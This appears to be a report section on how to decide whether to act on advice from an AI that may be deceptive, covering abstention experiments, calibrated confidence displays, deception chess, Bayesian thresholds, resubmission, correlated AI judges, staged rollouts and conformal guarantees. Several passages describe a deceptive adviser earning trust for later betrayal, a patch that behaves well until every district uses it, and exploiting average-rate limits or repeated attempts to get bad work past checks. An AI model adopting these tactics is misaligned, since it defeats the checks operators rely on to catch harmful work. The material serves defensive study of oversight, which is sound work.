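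*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions and could change each one after hearing from an AI. Some participants received advice on every decision. Others received none on two of the first six, and the researchers told them in the instructions that the AI would advise only when this was likely to be useful. The researchers then compared how often the groups took the AI's advice on the last two decisions.

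Self-described experts accepted the advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes declined to answer, compared with 38.2% if it had always answered. Everyone else accepted it slightly less often if the AI had sometimes declined (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. The self-described experts may have found it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion.

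This experiment measured willingness to take advice, not the ability to spot bad advice. The AI's advice was always sound, and it often recommended one good option to someone who had already chosen another. The AI also declined to advise at random, so its silence didn't indicate when it was reliable. The experts trusted it more because it seemed selective. A dishonest adviser could earn the same trust by declining a few questions that don't matter to it.

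### How much confidence information to show

An AI can also answer every question and say how sure it is. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) develops a way to predict which confidence display will work best. The method starts with an AI whose probabilities are *calibrated*, so that, for example, 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true are true. The researchers then measure V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing that the AI rates it true with probability x. They call V a *sufficient statistic* because designers can use it to compare displays without knowing why people respond as they do.

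In one experiment, 1,501 people each checked 30 statements, with the AI's probability for each statement on the screen. They were right about 73% of the time when the probability was 24%, 62% when it was 50%, and 79% when it was 81%. If half of the statements had a probability of 24% and the rest 81%, people who saw these figures would be right 76% of the time on average. If the display instead showed the average probability of 52.5% for every statement, they would be right only about 63% of the time.

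Showing the exact probability is best whenever V curves upwards, as it did here. If people make much less effort when the AI seems sure, V can curve downwards in places, and a vaguer display may be better. People in this experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided, but the effect on accuracy was too small to change the conclusion.

A second experiment tested the predictions, which were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. People were right 68.9% of the time when they saw only the overall share of true statements. They were right 72.3% of the time when they saw the AI's exact probability, and about as often (72.5%) when they saw one of three probabilities, like the colours of a traffic light.

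However, the AI alone would have been right about 73.3% of the time. People gave too much weight to their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false in the first experiment, 29% were true. The best arrangement let the AI decide whenever it was confident and left the rest to people. This raised accuracy to 74.9%, but the AI was then no longer only an adviser. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even this arrangement would do only negligibly better than the AI alone.

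The researchers could calibrate the AI because they had thousands of statements with known answers. A company has to calibrate its AI using its own records, which may contain too few patches with known results. It also can't rely on a deceptive adviser's probabilities, because the adviser may have behaved well on every patch in the record.

### Advice from someone who may be lying

Chess is convenient for studying such an adviser because computers already play far better than people and each game has a clear result. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes a player with a single AI adviser that is much stronger than either player. The adviser's goal, set at random, is either for the player to win or for the player to lose. The player knows the odds but not the adviser's goal, and a harmful adviser is likely enough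 that ignoring all the advice is better than following all of it.

Sometimes a player should follow an adviser that is probably hostile. If a prize is behind one of ten doors, a guess finds it 10% of the time. Following an adviser that knows where the prize is and has a 20% chance of being friendly doubles the player's chance to 20%. A chess player in a hopeless position also has little to lose by following advice. In most positions the decision is harder, because bad advice can lose a game that the player might have won alone.

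A friendly adviser's best move may look strange, and a hostile adviser can say anything the friendly one can. So the friendly adviser may have to recommend a weaker move whose value the player can see. To find out whether players use the advice at all, Miller and colleagues suggest having them choose a move before hearing the advice, then letting them keep that move or switch to a recommended one.

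The forum post *Deception Chess*, written by one of the participants, describes a related game that volunteers tried in 2023 with human advisers. Alex played against a computer of moderate strength, and three stronger players gave Alex advice. One adviser was honest and the other two wanted Alex to lose. Alex knew that some were lying but not which.

Alex won, but afterwards gave one of the liars a 70% probability of being the honest adviser. This liar had given mostly good advice to earn trust and planned to betray Alex later, but never got the chance because the computer played so badly. When the honest adviser recommended a queen move that could have lost the game, the same liar talked Alex out of it by making up a danger to the queen, which analysis after the game showed was real.

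Alex had focused on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and found this much easier than coming up with good moves unaided. Alex's experience fits Christiano's view that checking is easier than doing, and shows that someone can use advice well while being wrong about who is honest.

One informal game shows almost nothing about how often this works. Even if liars won 80% of such games, the player would still win one in five. Nobody played the same opponent without advisers for comparison, so Alex may have won because of the computer's mistakes. The liars were amateurs only moderately stronger than Alex, and one of them misjudged the most important position. The organiser arranged only two games in total. A useful test would need many games at several skill levels, including some with no advisers and some with only honest ones. The deceptive advisers would also need to be as much stronger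 than the player as a chess program is.

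## From a passed check to a decision to act

Suppose the electricity company's check accepts 90% of good patches and 5% of bad ones, and the adviser's latest patch passes. The engineer needs to know what share of the patches that pass are bad. The 5% figure is the share of bad patches that pass, so it doesn't mean that this patch is 95% likely to be good.

### What a pass does to the odds

The chance that an accepted patch is good depends on how many patches are good to begin with. If 900 of every 1,000 are good, the check accepts 810 good patches and 5 bad ones, so an accepted patch has a 99.4% chance of being good. If only 500 are good, the check accepts 450 good patches and 25 bad ones, and that chance falls to 94.7%.

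Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If a claim is true with probability *p* before the check, *t* is the true-acceptance rate and *f* the false-acceptance rate, then after a pass the claim is true with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

It is easier to use with odds, because a pass multiplies them by t/f, which is 18 here. Odds of 9 to 1 become 162 to 1, and even odds become 18 to 1.

Experts make this mistake too. In one study, physicians considered a patient with a 1% chance of cancer and a test that detects 80% of malignant tumours and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones. About 95 in 100 put the chance of cancer after a positive result at around 75%, but it is about 7.5%.

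The company can estimate *p* from the adviser's record on similar patches, but it needs a new estimate when it changes advisers. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to show that a weaker model's accepted answers are more often wrong, even if the check is equally good at catching both models' mistakes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programs that had passed a basic set of tests. When they ran more thorough tests, the weaker models' programs failed more often.

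The false-acceptance rate can change as well. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that tests accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs. The two findings are compatible, because a stronger model can write far fewer wrong programs even if the ones it writes are harder to catch. A company that measured *f* on last year's adviser should therefore measure it again on the current one.

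A good record means little if the adviser may be deceptive. But if the check is strong enough, *p*, the chance before the check that the answer is right, hardly matters. If a matrix product had only a 1% chance of being right, passing twenty runs of Freivalds' test would raise that chance to 99.99%.

### How sure is sure enough

Let *B* be what the company gains by acting on correct advice, and *L* what it loses by acting on wrong advice, both compared with not acting. On average, acting gains pB − (1 − p)L, where *p* is now the probability after the check. This is positive when

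p > L / (L + B).

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this threshold in medicine to decide when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient.

Suppose a good patch saves the company €1 million and a bad one costs it €99 million. Installing a patch is then worthwhile on average only if it is more than 99% likely to be good. Two patches passed the same check, but installing the one that is 99.4% likely to be good gains about €390,000 on average, while installing the one that is 94.7% likely to be good loses about €4.3 million.

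| Chance of being right before the check | After a pass | Acting pays if the loss is less than |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.94% | 1,782 times the benefit |
| 90% | 99.4% | 162 times the benefit |
| 50% | 94.7% | 18 times the benefit |
| 10% | 66.7% | 2 times the benefit |
| 1% | 15.4% | 0.18 times the benefit |

If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the company only has to decide whether more than about 85% of such patches are good before the check. It doesn't need an exact value of *p*.

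Djulbegovic and colleagues let decision makers weigh harms and benefits differently, so a company that counted losses twice as heavily would have a threshold of 99.5% and reject both patches. They also warn against counting the same risk twice. If "bad" means a patch has a fault, and only one fault in ten causes a blackout, *L* should be a tenth of the cost of a blackout.

A further check is worth running only if its result could change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that an imperfect check can do this only in a middle range of stakes. In the example, the chance that a patch is good falls from 90% to 49% if it fails the check. If the loss is less than about 95% of the benefit, the company should install the patch even after a failure. If the loss is more than 162 times the benefit, it should reject the patch even after a pass. In either case, the company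 can skip the check.

### Submitting until something passes

A false-acceptance rate of 5% applies to a single attempt. If the adviser submits ten wrong patches and the check's errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

This is a problem even with an honest adviser. Suppose the adviser gets 90% of its attempts right on half of the company's requests and cannot solve the other half. With one attempt per request, 94% of the accepted patches are good. With ten attempts, nearly every solvable request ends with an accepted patch, but so do 40% of the unsolvable ones, and only 71% of the accepted patches are good.

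Real tasks vary in difficulty in much the same way. In data that Iyengar analysed, a small Llama model had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, the model would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts at a programming task was often below ten, even if computing power were free. The best number could be zero when the harm from a wrong program outweighed the benefit of a right one.

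The company can limit the adviser to three attempts, which keeps the probability of accepting a wrong patch below 15%. It can also make the check stricter with each attempt, a method statisticians call *alpha-spending*. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) explains how this method divides the total permitted error into shares, one for each attempt. With a total of 5%, the first attempt might get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts the adviser makes.

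An equal split is simpler, but *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) points out that it requires fixing the maximum number of attempts in advance. With shrinking shares, a good patch on a late attempt has to pass a very strict check. This hardly matters for Freivalds' test, because halving the share each time only raises the number of runs from six on the first attempt to eleven on the sixth. It matters much more if a stricter check takes an engineer another week.

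Another option is to accumulate evidence across attempts and accept only when it reaches 1/δ, as in the step-by-step questioning of an adviser. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, developed such a rule for AI systems that write, test and revise their own work:

1. Beforehand, the developer collects wrong programs that scored well on the tests.
2. After each attempt, the rule compares the new program's score with the scores in this collection.
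3. A score that few of the wrong programs reached multiplies the evidence by more than 1, and an ordinary score multiplies it by less than 1.
4. The rule releases the program once the evidence reaches a threshold, such as 10 for an error limit of 10%.

In the experiment, 24 of the 170 wrong programs in the collection had passed all 30 visible tests. A perfect score was therefore weak evidence and multiplied the total by only about 1.56. One correct program needed six perfect scores before the rule released it.

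The model failed all ten attempts on 30 tasks, and Cho and Sun's rule released no program for any of them. A simpler rule, which stopped when the score settled at a high level, released a wrong program for seven of them. On the 148 tasks that the model solved at least once, Cho and Sun's rule released a program 77% of the time, and every one was correct. But with only 30 unsolved tasks, the true error rate on such tasks could still be about 10%.

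The guarantee assumes that, whatever has happened before, a wrong program's next score is no more likely to be high than a random score from the collection. This is false if the model keeps repeating one mistake. In one example, a wrong program passed 29 of the 30 tests on every attempt, and the evidence for it grew to 5.5 by the tenth. Four more attempts with the same score would have taken it past 10. The guarantee also covers only tasks that the system cannot solve, so the rule may release a wrong program on a task that the system would have solved later.

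*E-valuator*, by Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), follows a single piece of work as an AI agent carries it out. After each step, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed attempt than in a successful one, and it stops the agent if this ratio gets too high. In its main form, the method limits how often it rejects correct work, and this limit holds even if the engineer looks at the ratio after every step. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a principal who is more worried about accepting wrong work has to swap the hypotheses of success and failure.

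### Checks that fail together

If two checks each miss 5% of bad patches, and their failures are independent, both miss only 0.25%. As with critics that share a blind spot, the figure is higher if they tend to miss the same patches. If *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, the probability that both miss is

f² + ρf(1 − f).

AI models' errors can be highly correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

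With a correlation of 0.56, the two checks would both miss 2.9% of bad patches, almost 12 times as many as two independent checks would. If a patch had even odds of being good before the checks, it would be 99.7% likely to be good after passing two independent checks, but only about 96.5% likely after passing these two. The company's threshold is 99%, so it should install the patch if the checks are independent, but not if their correlation is 0.56.

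Buying the second model from a different company may not help much. In a larger comparison by Hossain and colleagues, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers as between models from one provider. The error correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. On one of two datasets, a mixed panel of 11 judges did slightly worse than the three leading models alone.

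*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, so this overlap may grow as models improve.

Even unanimous agreement among models can be weak evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included questions that divided them, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

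Adding judges can make accepted answers less reliable. A wrong answer that fools most judges is more likely to pass a majority vote than a check by one judge. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Voting makes accepted answers less reliable if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones, which happened on that test but not on a set of science questions.

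Extra checks can still be worth having when their errors overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of a missile-interception program and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. When three versions voted on each output, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, though it would have been below one if failures were independent.

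A second reviewer may also help because it is better at finding errors, rather than because it differs from the first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 43% of them, while one by Claude and one by another model found 57%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

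The company should therefore use patches with known faults to measure how often its checks miss the same faulty patch, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. To be 95% confident that two checks jointly miss at most 0.25% of faulty patches, it would have to test about 1,200 faulty patches and have none pass both checks.

### Acting in stages

When no check is strong enough, the company can sometimes test the advice by following part of it. It could run the patch in a simulator, then alongside the old software without letting the patch control anything, then in one small district with the old software ready to take over.

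The patch that is 94.7% likely to be good would lose €4.3 million on average if the company installed it everywhere. Installing it first in a district with 1% of the customers would lose about €43,000 on average, because the potential gain and loss are both a hundredth as large. If this trial would expose a bad patch 90% of the time, a clean result raises the odds that the patch is good from 18:1 to 180:1, or 99.4%, and the company can then install it everywhere. The two steps together gain about €380,000 on average. If the trial would expose fewer than 82% of bad patches, a clean result would not be enough to justify installing the patch everywhere.

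Several clean trials are better evidence than one if they are independent. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), which studies approval through a series of trials, explains that evidence of the kind Cho and Sun use can be multiplied across independent trials. Ten trials in the same mild spring are not independent in this sense, because none of them would expose a fault that appears only in a winter storm.

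A small trial can also miss faults that depend on scale. If the patch handles an overload by sending power to neighbouring districts, it may work while those districts still run the old software. Once every district has the patch, they may all send power to one another at the same time.

Delayed harm is harder to deal with. If the patch wears out transformers in five years instead of thirty, a one-year trial will probably look like a success. The company can measure transformer temperatures as an early sign, but then it relies on a theory of how heat causes wear.

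Some actions can't be tried on a small scale and then reversed. If the company publishes a confidential map of its grid, for example, it can't limit who sees the map or undo the disclosure. Even when a step looks reversible, the company should test the reversal, because the old software offers no protection if it can't take over while the new software is failing.

A deceptive adviser could write a patch that behaves well until it detects that every district is using it. The company can make this harder by choosing the trial districts at random and giving the patch the same data it would receive in full use. But even a long series of successful trials would not expose an adviser that gives good advice to earn trust for a later betrayal, as one of the liars in the chess game did.

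### Guarantees for every claim and guarantees on average

Freivalds' test limits the false-acceptance rate for every wrong product, no matter who supplies it. Most methods for judging AI output limit only the average error rate over many cases. In *selective prediction*, for example, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, which its developers set so that, say, 95% of its answers are right.

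*Conformal* methods set such a threshold by ranking. Suppose the company has scored 99 patches that turned out to be bad. It accepts a new patch only if at most four of those 99 scored as high or higher. If the new patch is also bad and differs from the others only by chance, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it passes at most 5% of the time.

This 5% is an average over the collections the company might have gathered. With a particular collection of 99, the true rate could easily be 9%. The argument also fails if the adviser writes the new patch after learning why the last one failed, because the new patch is then no longer like a random draw from the same group. Cho and Sun say this is why they don't rely on the usual conformal argument.

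Other methods adjust as results come in. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) combine a quick score with a more thorough check, such as a review by an expert. They prove that if the scores are calibrated, the best policy is to reject answers that score below one threshold, accept those above a second, and send the rest for the thorough check. Their algorithm learns the thresholds as it goes, and also sends a few random answers with very high or very low scores for the thorough check. It keeps the share of wrong answers that get accepted close to a chosen limit, without assuming anything about the questions, the AI or the quick score.

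*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) also learns when to act, with a guarantee that holds at every point in time. It works best if someone also checks the cases in which it declined to act. Without those checks, the guarantee still holds, but the system may never learn that it could safely act more often.

An average can hide a large risk in the cases that matter most. Suppose that out of 1,000 bad patches, 900 affect routine settings and 100 affect emergency controls. If the company accepts 9 of the routine patches and 41 of the emergency ones, its overall false-acceptance rate is 5%, but its rate for emergency controls is 41%. The company can set a separate limit for each group if it has enough past cases in each.

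Separate limits do not protect against an adviser that chooses when to be wrong. If a company catches 19 harmless mistakes but installs the one patch that blacks out the city, it still meets a 5% limit on the share of bad patches accepted.
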